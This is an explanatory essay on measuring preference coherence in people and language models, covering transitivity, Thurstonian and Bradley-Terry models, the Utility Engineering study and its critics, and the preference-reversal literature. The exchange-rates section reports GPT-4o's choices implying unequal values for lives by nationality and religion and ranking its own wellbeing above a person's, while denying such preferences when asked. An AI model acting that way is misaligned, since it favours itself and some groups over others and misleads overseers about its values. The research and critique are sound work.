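# Measuring how coherent the preferences of people and language models are

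## What coherent preferences are and how they are tested

A chooser has coherent preferences when one ranking of the options fits all of its choices. Psychologists and economists have tested people for coherence for more than seventy years, and other researchers have tested animals. Since 2023, researchers have run similar tests on language models, the text-predicting AI systems that most people know as chat assistants.

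Preferences are most plainly incoherent when they form a circle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave several models a series of dilemmas in which a runaway car will kill one of two people and the model has to pick which. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

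Three choices like these form a cycle, and no ranking is consistent with all of them. The person ranked first to be sacrificed would have been picked in both of their comparisons, but each of the three was picked once and spared once. Reversing any one of the choices would restore a ranking, so we can't tell from the cycle alone which choice is inconsistent with the others. A chooser with no preferences who flipped a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

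### From a ranking to numbers

Someone who prefers A to B ranks A strictly above B, and someone who is indifferent ranks them equally. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences that meet both conditions "coherent" in *Utility Engineering*, a study of 23 language models. They avoid the more usual word, "rational", because it has other connotations.

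A person's ranking has a gap when they have reached no judgment about how two options, such as two jobs, compare. This differs from indifference, which means they have compared the two and found them equally good.

A utility function assigns numbers to the options so that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher number. For a finite list, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such numbers exist, and counting is enough to find them. Each option's score is the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If the chooser prefers A to B, transitivity ensures that A's count includes every option in B's count. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A's score is higher. Tied options get equal scores by the same argument. This method fails for the runaway-car cycle, because all three people score 2 although no two of them tie.

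These numbers record order and nothing else. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 7 and 0.

### Choices that vary

All of this assumes that a chooser always makes the same choice from a given pair, but real choosers do not. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had people choose between pairs of gambles, showing them each pair four times. Among the 155 people and 47 pairs in the analysis, two answers by the same person to the same question agreed 80.7 percent of the time. Keeping the questions in the same order made no difference. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) found that people are less consistent the closer they are to indifference. A language model's choices vary for a different reason, which is the starting point of *Do large language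 models rank moral values?* (2026). The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so its choice is a distribution over the two options.

Some cycles are therefore bound to turn up by accident. Suppose each person in the gamble experiment had a perfect ranking and slipped on 11 percent of choices at random. Two answers to the same question would then agree about 80 percent of the time, close to the real figure, and roughly one triple in ten would still come out as a cycle. (The supposition is crude, since real slips cluster near indifference.)

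The psychologist Amos Tversky concluded in 1969 that "preference should be defined in a probabilistic fashion," in a passage that *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) quotes at the start of its review. Most tests since then have used choice probabilities, which require a probabilistic version of transitivity. The two best-known versions both start from the condition that A is chosen over B at least half the time and B is chosen over C at least half the time.

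- Weak stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C at least half the time. Majority choices, in other words, form a ranking with possible ties, as *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) puts it.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the two other rates.

If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50 percent of the time. The strong version requires at least 80 percent, the larger of the two rates. A moderate version, less common in the literature, requires at least 60 percent, the smaller of the two.

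People often violate the strong version, but a violation doesn't by itself show that they lack a consistent ranking, because some pairs are harder to compare than others. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) describe a 1969 experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against a rectangle of similar shape but only 67 percent of the time against one of a different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal ones. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the 67 percent figure to be at least 85 percent, even though the rectangles can be clearly ranked by area.

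### Two models of noisy choice

In a random utility model each option's utility varies at random from choice to choice, and the option with the higher draw wins. The Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927, gives each option x a normal distribution with its own mean, μₓ, and its own variance, σₓ². In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the draws are independent, so the difference between two of them is normal as well, and the chance of choosing x over y is

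$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

with Φ standing for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Take means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1 and 1. Then z is 1 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The chooser picks the better option roughly three times in four. Raise both variances to 4 and the rate falls to 0.64, with the means unchanged.

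The Bradley-Terry model needs only a score θ for each option and uses a logistic curve:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{\theta_x}}{e^{\theta_x}+e^{\theta_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_x-\theta_y)}}$$

A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. Some papers rescale the scores to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a gap of 600 means a win rate of about 97 percent.

Researchers fit one of these models to a set of pairwise choices and then check how well it predicts comparisons that they held back. A good fit suggests that one scale of value lies behind the choices. The implications of a bad fit depend on the model's assumptions about noise. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they test language models against that benchmark. This is true when the noise has the same distribution for every option, as in the Bradley-Terry model,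 but not for a Thurstonian model with unequal variances. Let A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then A beats B 99 percent of the time and B beats C 62 percent of the time, but A beats C 74 percent of the time, below the 99 percent that strong stochastic transitivity requires. A violation is therefore evidence against a single ranking with uniform noise, but the choices could still come from a single ranking with more noise on some options than on others.

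Even the weak version can fail for a chooser who follows a ranking on every occasion. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student who meets an adviser three times a week and each time offers a choice of two meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so each day has its own transitive ranking. Over the months, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. The cycle appears only in these totals. This adviser fits the broad definition of a random utility model, but the utilities of the three places change together from day to day, and neither formula above can reproduce the pattern.

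### Gambles

Expected utility sets a stricter standard for preferences over gambles. It values a gamble as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes: if a car has utility 10 and getting nothing has utility 0, a 30 percent chance of the car has utility 3. The formula depends on a condition called independence. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B and is offered two gambles. One gives A with some probability and C otherwise, and the other gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Independence requires the chooser to prefer the gamble with A, whatever C is, because the part the gambles share should not matter. A chooser can rank every gamble transitively and still violate independence.

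### What counts as a choice

A stated preference is what a chooser says it would prefer when nothing depends on the answer, while a revealed preference is one implied by its actual choices. Economists developed the idea of revealed preference to study purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the basket they bought, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). A set of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if these preferences never form a cycle. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how close other sets of purchases come to satisfying it.

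The line between stated and revealed preferences is harder to draw for language models, since a model has no money to spend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) treat a preference as revealed when the model has to do the task it chooses. The model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do that task. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same procedure. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collect stated preferences over outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and the model's answer does not bring about any of these outcomes. The terms are used loosely, however. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) call a preference revealed when a model answers a question about investment portfolios with one letter, although these preferences are stated under the definition above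 because no money moves.

Most of these experiments use forced choice, in which the chooser must pick one of the options offered. Tversky's main 1969 experiment also used it, asking each participant to choose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs from a set of five, twenty times per pair, with no way to express indifference. The format produces clean data, but it makes every chooser's preferences look complete, because an answer about a pair the chooser hasn't ranked looks like any other answer. The substitutes for a test of completeness are weak. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a chooser who is indifferent between options also has complete preferences. Buchanan and Foster measure how much probability a model assigns to the permitted labels, which is closer to testing whether it follows instructions.

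Some designs do not require models to pick one of the listed options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also accepts the answers "Equal" and "Depends", leaves them out when it builds rankings, and reports separately how often models use them. *Social Priors* lets a model opt out and fixes the utility of doing so at zero. Free-choice designs list no options. Wang and colleagues told models that they had free time and recorded what the models wrote or did. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility.

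### How researchers question a language model

The standard prompt is short. In *Utility Engineering* it describes two states of the world under the labels A and B, asks which the model would prefer, and requests a single letter in reply. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A rule called softmax converts the scores u into probabilities:

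$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The number τ is the temperature, which the experimenter can usually set. If A has a score of 2, B has a score of 1 and these are the only possible tokens, the model answers A 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, this share approaches 100 percent.

Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is a random utility model. If you add a random draw from a particular skewed distribution, scaled by the temperature, to each score and pick the label with the highest total, the probability of picking each label is exactly its softmax probability. With two labels, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Following this rule doesn't guarantee that a language model's preferences are coherent, because the scores belong to the letters A and B in one particular prompt. A kayak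 can score differently against a horse than against ten dollars, and its score can change when it moves from A to B. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat transitivity as something to test.

When researchers can see a model's scores, they can read the probability of each letter directly. Otherwise they ask the question many times and count the answers. Direct reading loses little if the model puts nearly all the probability on the two labels. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* the labels together received 99.99 percent of the probability on average for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 98.9 percent for Gemini and 98.4 percent for Llama 4. But the first token's probabilities capture only an immediate answer. A model in a reasoning mode writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, so researchers have to let it finish and record what it picks if they want to include the effect of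 that thinking.

In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues give the model each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0. With only ten answers, the standard error is about 16 percentage points when the true rate is one half. They also ask every question with the options in both orders and pool the results, because a model may favor an option because of its position or label, a tendency known as position bias. Chawla and colleagues also use both orders, with four wordings of each question and random labels. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 124,750 pairs, so the experimenters query only some of them, favoring pairs with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons, and use the fitted model to predict the rest.

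### Four readings of the results

One interpretation, which Mazeika and colleagues build into their model, is that the chooser has a single utility function and its inconsistent choices are noise around it. Another is that the chooser constructs a preference only when asked for one. The best-known evidence for this is preference reversal. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes how many people choose a safe gamble over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. It is also possible that the chooser has no complete ranking, and that forced choice makes it answer even when it has no preference between the two options. Or the ranking may be real but not motivate the chooser to act. Wang and colleagues report some support for this possibility from an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work and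 found no reliable effect.

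## The view that choices reveal one utility function plus noise

If a language model's choices come from a single utility function, its answers to some questions should predict its answers to others. For example, if it chooses a horse over a kayak and the kayak over ten dollars, it should also choose the horse over ten dollars. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on a large scale in February 2025, and their results remain the fullest case for treating a model's choices as one ranking plus noise.

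### Fitting the utilities

The 500 outcomes range from trivial to catastrophic. They include the model receiving a coffee mug, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, the Federal Reserve raising interest rates, Japan granting citizenship to some AIs, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The study tested eighteen open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

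In the standard prompt, the experimenters call the two outcomes "observations about the state of the world" and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They pool ten answers from each order of the outcomes, so a model that answers "A" all twenty times chooses each outcome ten times, and the pair counts as a tie.

The experimenters choose which pairs to ask about as they go:

1. They pair each outcome with two others at random, which gives 500 pairs, and put these to the model.
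2. They fit the Thurstonian model, searching for the mean and variance of each outcome that best reproduce the observed choice rates.
3. Among the pairs they have not yet asked about, they look for those in the lowest tenth for the gap between the two means and also in the lowest fifth for how often the two outcomes have already appeared. They draw up to 500 of these, and relax both limits if too few pairs qualify.
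4. They ask about the new pairs, fit the model again and return to step 3.

The experimenters prioritize close pairs because the others provide little information. For example, it is easy to predict how a model will rank a kayak against an asteroid strike. The process ends after 8,965 pairs, about 7 percent of all possible pairs. At twenty answers per pair, this gives about 179,000 answers for each language model, which the experimenters use to estimate 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

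They then test the fitted utilities on other pairs, drawn at random. A prediction is correct if the outcome with the higher fitted utility is the one the model chose more often. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0 percent of these choices, Mazeika and colleagues report in a later version of the paper. When they ran the same procedure on a simulated chooser that answered at random, the accuracy was 50.3 percent, so the method does not find rankings where there are none. Cycles turned up in about 2.5 percent of GPT-4o's triples and 33 percent of the random chooser's, once we convert the published logarithms. (Coin flips should in theory give 25 percent.)

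These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model answers each question in isolation. They are less informative about the remaining 8 percent of pairs, because the accuracy score counts every miss the same way. Some of those pairs must be near-ties, where chance can decide the majority of twenty answers, but others could be consistent departures from the ranking. Easy questions also raise the score, since a random pair from such a varied list will often have an obvious answer.

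### Tests that go beyond order

Thurstonian utilities measure how far apart two outcomes are as well as which is preferred, because the model estimates the distance from how consistently the chooser picks one over the other. Gambles are a separate way to measure the same distances. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1 for a car and −1 for a mug. Under expected utility, a 50 percent chance of each has a utility of 0, so the chooser should choose the gamble about half the time when the alternative is any outcome with a utility of 0.

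Mazeika and colleagues ran this test by adding gambles to the list, fitting utilities to them from each model's choices, and comparing each gamble's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The average error ranged from roughly 0.3 in the best models to 1.0 in the worst, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. This is some of the best evidence for a common scale, since a chooser could easily be consistent about sure outcomes and erratic about gambles. But the test is hard to pass only when a gamble's prizes have very different utilities. If the utilities are nearly equal, any chooser who places the gamble somewhere between the prizes will come close to the average.

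The researchers also used events whose probabilities the model had to estimate. The fitted utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by the model's estimate of each candidate's chances. This suggests that the model's ranking gives its beliefs about the world roughly the right weight.

Another experiment looked for instrumental value, meaning the value something has because of what it leads to. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not. If he works hard, he has a 70 percent chance of being promoted and a 30 percent chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't work hard, the chances are 20 and 80 percent. If the promotion has a utility of 2 and burning out has a utility of −1, the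 value of working hard should be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, and the value of not doing so should be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. The researchers compared the four fitted utilities in each scenario with this pattern and found a fairly close match in the more capable models.

As a control, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work made promotion less likely. The fit was then poor, even for capable models. They conclude that models value some outcomes as means to an end. A simpler explanation is that the models rate "works hard" highly just because the phrase has pleasant associations, which would also produce a good fit with the realistic probabilities and a poor fit with the unrealistic ones.

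### Looking inside the model and at free answers

Each layer of a language model turns text into lists of numbers called hidden states. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on these hidden states to predict each outcome's fitted mean and variance. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with the weights chosen to make the prediction. The probes' predictions were close to chance in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model probed, but nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities themselves in Llama 3.3 70B.

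The probe reads one outcome at a time, so the model has not yet seen any alternative, but its hidden state already contains something close to the outcome's place in the ranking. This counts against the idea that a model works out a preference only when it faces a particular pair. The result doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses. A probe can pick up anything that correlates with utility, such as how cheerful a sentence sounds, and larger models have longer hidden states, which give a probe more values to predict from. To show that the signal affects choices, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the choices change.

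In the free-answer test, models answer open questions, such as the one about the museum fire, without the letters A and B. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility maximization, which is a generous label because the models are still answering hypothetical questions with no real consequences. The test does show that the ranking carries over imperfectly from one format to another.

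### Agreement between models

The researchers also compared the models with each other by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of models' lists of 500 utilities. This measure is 1 when two lists are proportional, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that it comes from overlapping training text.

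Some of this convergence would appear even if every model had the same underlying ranking from the start, because a weak model's fitted utilities are largely noise, and that noise is uncorrelated with other models' utilities. The similarity between models must then rise as the noise shrinks. Shrinking noise does not explain why strong models agree with each other.

### Exchange rates between lives

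The best-known results of the paper are its exchange rates. To compute them, the researchers write outcomes that differ only in who benefits and how many, such as some number of people from a given country being saved from a terminal illness. They fit a utility to each outcome as before, and then draw a curve through the utilities for each group X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

N is the number of people, and the logarithm means that going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. An exchange rate answers the question of how many people from group Y have the same utility as a given number from group X. If both curves have the same slope a, setting them equal gives

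$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X} = \exp\left(\frac{b_X - b_Y}{a}\right)$$

When the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of people. The researchers compute rates in both directions and combine them, so that a rate of 10 one way is always one tenth the other way. They leave out any group whose utilities fit the curve badly.

Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues find that GPT-4o's choices imply trading roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for the life of 1 atheist. Its choices also rank lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a similar experiment with years of healthy life, they rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, GPT-4o may answer that it has no such preferences.

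Because the formula is exponential, these rates are very sensitive to the slope and to the gap between the two curves. With a slope of 0.5, a rate of 10 to 1 requires a gap of 1.15. If every outcome has a variance of 1, the model would then choose the favored group 79 percent of the time when the numbers are equal. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of only 0.23 produces the same rate, and the model would choose the favored group 56 percent of the time. A rate of 10 to 1 could therefore reflect a strong preference, or a weak one combined with little sensitivity to numbers.

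### Rating outcomes or rating news

Critics of the exchange rates have focused on the word "observations" in the prompt. The prompt does not say that choosing one option prevents the other, although the experimenters describe the result as a trade in which some people live and others die. A model could instead be choosing which of two pieces of news it would rather hear, and news has implications beyond the event it reports.

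Suppose a chooser values all lives equally and learns that N people have been saved from cholera. In Bangladesh, where the disease is common, this news is worth N lives. In Switzerland, where cholera is almost unknown, the chooser would infer an outbreak from the same news. If it expects 0.9 further deaths for every person saved, the news is worth only 0.1 × N lives. If utility is a times the logarithm of this value, the Swiss curve lies a × ln 10 below the Bangladeshi one, and the formula gives an exchange rate of 10 Swiss lives to 1 Bangladeshi life, even though the chooser values them equally.

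One critic reran the released code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, rewording each option to state which group is saved and which group dies. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller, although they did not vanish. The new wording should have changed little if the models had treated the original question as a trade.

Mazeika replied in an online discussion of the paper that the prompt was meant to make the model evaluate the state of the world that each observation implies, relative to some assumed baseline. He added that terminal illness exists everywhere, so news of it in one country doesn't have the extra implications that news of cholera does. His team had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", to rule out differences in health care, and the utilities barely changed. He argued that when the options are two groups of patients, the question clearly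 implies that only one group is saved.

The point about terminal illness weakens the cholera example, but it does not explain the rewording experiment's result. If models already read the question as a choice between two groups, spelling this out should not have shrunk the gaps. Defending the prompt as a question about news is also in some tension with saying that it plainly describes a trade.

Mazeika's larger concession was that a model has no single utility function. He reported that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, and compared the two sets of values to fast and slow thinking in people. This makes the claim much narrower, because one utility function may describe a model's immediate answers to one form of question while another describes its answers after reasoning.

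The critic also noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes rank $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika attributed this to the limited number of comparisons and said the sums mostly fall into the right order when the experimenters ask about every pair. So some of the noise in these utilities comes from the measurement, not the model's choices.

The version of the paper that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later in 2025 keeps the main results, including the 10-to-1 rate for American and Japanese lives. It adds the random chooser and a discussion of limitations, in which the researchers acknowledge that each model can assume its own baseline. For instance, a model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to observing that it has been cured. The researchers say they find little distortion in practice. This version does not include the results for models that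 reason first, which Mazeika had said would be added.

Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models. Readers noticed a large difference between the values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for the same group. An exchange rate that changes with the group's name cannot measure how much a model values the people in it. The evidence for the ranking of varied outcomes is much stronger than the evidence for these numerical rates.

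### Where a shared ranking could come from

If strong models largely agree in their rankings, the obvious source is the human writing they all learn from. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested whether a model picks up what people value even when it could not have learned this from a published survey. They showed Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Their analysis includes 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. Before publishing any of the human results, they then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4 and prompted it to choose as a person would.

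GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who read the same pair of stories agreed 61 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 percent of the time when it answered at once (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68 percent when it reasoned first (0.36).

This does not mean that the model knows people better than they know themselves. One person's answers are a poor guide to another's because people answer erratically and want different things. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate these two causes by asking some questions again. Suppose a person answers at random in a share r of cases and gives their real preference in the rest. Two answers to the same question are then related only if both are real, so the correlation between them is the probability of that, (1 − r)². When people saw the same pair again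 four weeks later, the correlation between their answers was 0.49, so r is about 0.30. For GPT-5.4, r was 0.09 without reasoning and 0.06 with it.

Disagreement between people accounts for the rest. After removing the noise, the researchers estimate that people split 80 to 20, on average, over which story in a pair they prefer. A model that always inferred the majority's preference correctly, but had GPT-5.4's level of noise, would reach a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with a random person. GPT-5.4 comes close to this ceiling. The researchers estimate that it correctly infers the majority's preference for 86 percent of pairs when it answers immediately and 92 percent when it reasons first, though the margins of error include 100 percent.

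The agreement extends to how much things are worth. The researchers expressed the appeal of each of the 28 basic stories as an equivalent amount of income. The values from GPT-5.4's immediate answers rose one for one with the human values and accounted for 84 percent of their variation. With reasoning, the model's values accounted for only 58 percent, and its valuation of a longer life differed significantly from the human one. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which story people would choose but worse at matching the trade-offs behind their choices.

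Giving the model a respondent's age, sex, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. It seems to have learned what a typical American wants, but not how preferences differ between people. That fits the convergence between models, since systems that learn the same average from similar text will produce similar rankings. Learning this average does not explain the exchange rates between nationalities, because Mazeika and colleagues did not ask people those questions. Their comparisons with human politics and their citizen assembly use language models to simulate people.

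A ranking that a model learned from text can also change with more training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 comparisons to match the votes of a simulated assembly of US citizens. On held-out comparisons, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. In free-form answers, it named its own highest-utility option 30.0 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent before this training.

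Even without new training, a line at the top of the prompt can change a model's preference ranking. The researchers told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The same network can thus produce many rankings, and the utility function that researchers recover from an ordinary prompt describes the assistant character the model plays by default.

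## The view that preferences are constructed by the way they are asked for

The evidence for a single ranking comes mostly from one kind of question, a choice between two options. If a chooser has a ranking, other kinds of question should recover it too. Someone who would rather play one bet than another should also ask a higher price for giving it up. But in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people often ask a higher price for the bet they would not choose. Slovic and other psychologists later argued that people often have no stored preference to report, so they construct one when asked, and that the form of the question affects which features of the options they weigh most.

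### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The experiments used pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost equal average payoffs, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose from six such pairs and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time but put the higher price on it only 12 percent of the time. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students asked more for the long shot.

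Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, usually by too little. A $4 prize leaves almost no room for overpricing, while a $16 prize leaves plenty. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the prize matters less. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. When the long shot carried the larger possible loss, students chose the safe bet 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it did not. Losses had no comparable effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes affected prices but had almost no correlation with choices (−0.03). If both answers came from a single utility number, anything that changed that number should have affected both.

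The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. They answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. To set a price, a student named an amount, and the wheel then produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise the student played it. Under this rule, the best price to name is the lowest amount the student would really accept, because a higher price risks losing a good sale and a lower one risks selling for too little.

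Reversals still occurred. One student, whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards, three times chose a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he priced the first at 400 points every time, deducting nothing for the chance of losing, and the second at 500, 650 and 550.

Random slips of a simple kind cannot produce these results. Suppose that students truly prefer the safe bet in a share p of cases, and that they slip at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins on both tasks and d the share in which the long shot does. In a share b, the student chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher, and in a share c the opposite happens. The slip rates then cancel out:

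$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The left side cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. In the first experiment a, b, c and d were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which makes the right side 0.29. The other two experiments give 0.27 and 0.30. No value of p fits any of the three experiments, although the second is close to the limit.

### Trying to explain the reversals away

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino in 1973, where gamblers played with their own money, and found the same pattern. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments openly designed to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They tested whether it came from weak incentives, confusion or participants' suspicion of psychologists. The reversals persisted and became more common when people were paid according to their decisions. Collins and James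 (2015) also describe the effect as robust to Grether and Plott's changes.

A reversal could mean that the person's preferences form a cycle, or only that the person set a bad price. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by also having people choose between each bet and a sure sum that fell between the prices they had set for the two bets. For example, someone who chose the safe bet over the long shot, but priced the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6, might also choose between each bet and $5.

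| Choices against $5 | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over $5, and $5 over safe bet | Cycle | 10% |
| $5 over both bets | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Both bets over $5 | Safe bet underpriced | 6% |
| Safe bet over $5, and $5 over long shot | Both bets mispriced | 18% |

In nine out of ten preference reversals, the person's choices were transitive, but the prices they gave were inconsistent with those choices. This limits what Mazeika and colleagues' results can show about language models. Their main test fits a ranking to some choices and uses it to predict others, so people who reverse their preferences between choosing and pricing could easily pass it.

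### How much could noise explain?

The calculation above assumes that everyone slips at the same rate. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, drop this assumption. If everyone in a group slightly prefers a safe bet to a risky one, they might choose the safe bet 90 percent of the time but, because they find pricing harder, price it higher only 55 percent of the time. The group would look more cautious when choosing than when pricing, even though nobody's preference changed. The weakest version of the researchers' test only requires each person's two rates to fall on the same side of 50 percent.

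O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments, most of which showed the familiar gap between choices and prices. But even under their strictest assumptions, only 20 percent of them had results that were statistically distinguishable from what stable preferences with noise would produce.

The test has little power, as they acknowledge. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment can satisfy the weakest condition only if students preferred the long shot in at least 77 percent of cases and still chose the safe bet in more than a third of those. That is hard to reconcile with how strong the students said their preferences were. Their ratings averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and were just as high when students reversed their preferences as when they did not.

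O'Donoghue and colleagues then tested newer data in which the same people made both choices and valuations, and they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groupings. The test assumes that preferences and noise are normally distributed, so some of the rejections could have occurred because that assumption was wrong. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, but less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. The way the question is asked does seem to affect the answer, but overpricing of long shots cannot fully explain the effect.

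Preferences may also be stable but some comparisons harder than others, which would distort the answers in predictable ways. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) develops this idea and applies it to choices about delay as well as risk. Participants mostly chose payments with shorter delays over those with longer ones, but on average they put higher values on the payments with longer delays. An explanation based only on how people price gambles would not cover this.

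### Arbitrary levels in a sensible order

Preferences can look orderly even when their starting point is arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked whether each student would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of the student's social security number, and then asked for the most the student would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

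Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16, though the digits should not matter. Their rankings of similar products varied much less. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with only a range of acceptable prices, settle on a point in that range when they first answer, and keep later answers consistent with it. For example, someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine must then value a rare one at more than $25.

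In a second experiment, 132 people heard a sample of an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again. People whose first question mentioned 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those whose first question mentioned 10 cents wanted about 40 cents.

Replications have found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the anchoring procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect than the original. The threefold gap in keyboard prices, which comes from one class of 55 students, is therefore a poor guide to how far an anchor usually moves people.

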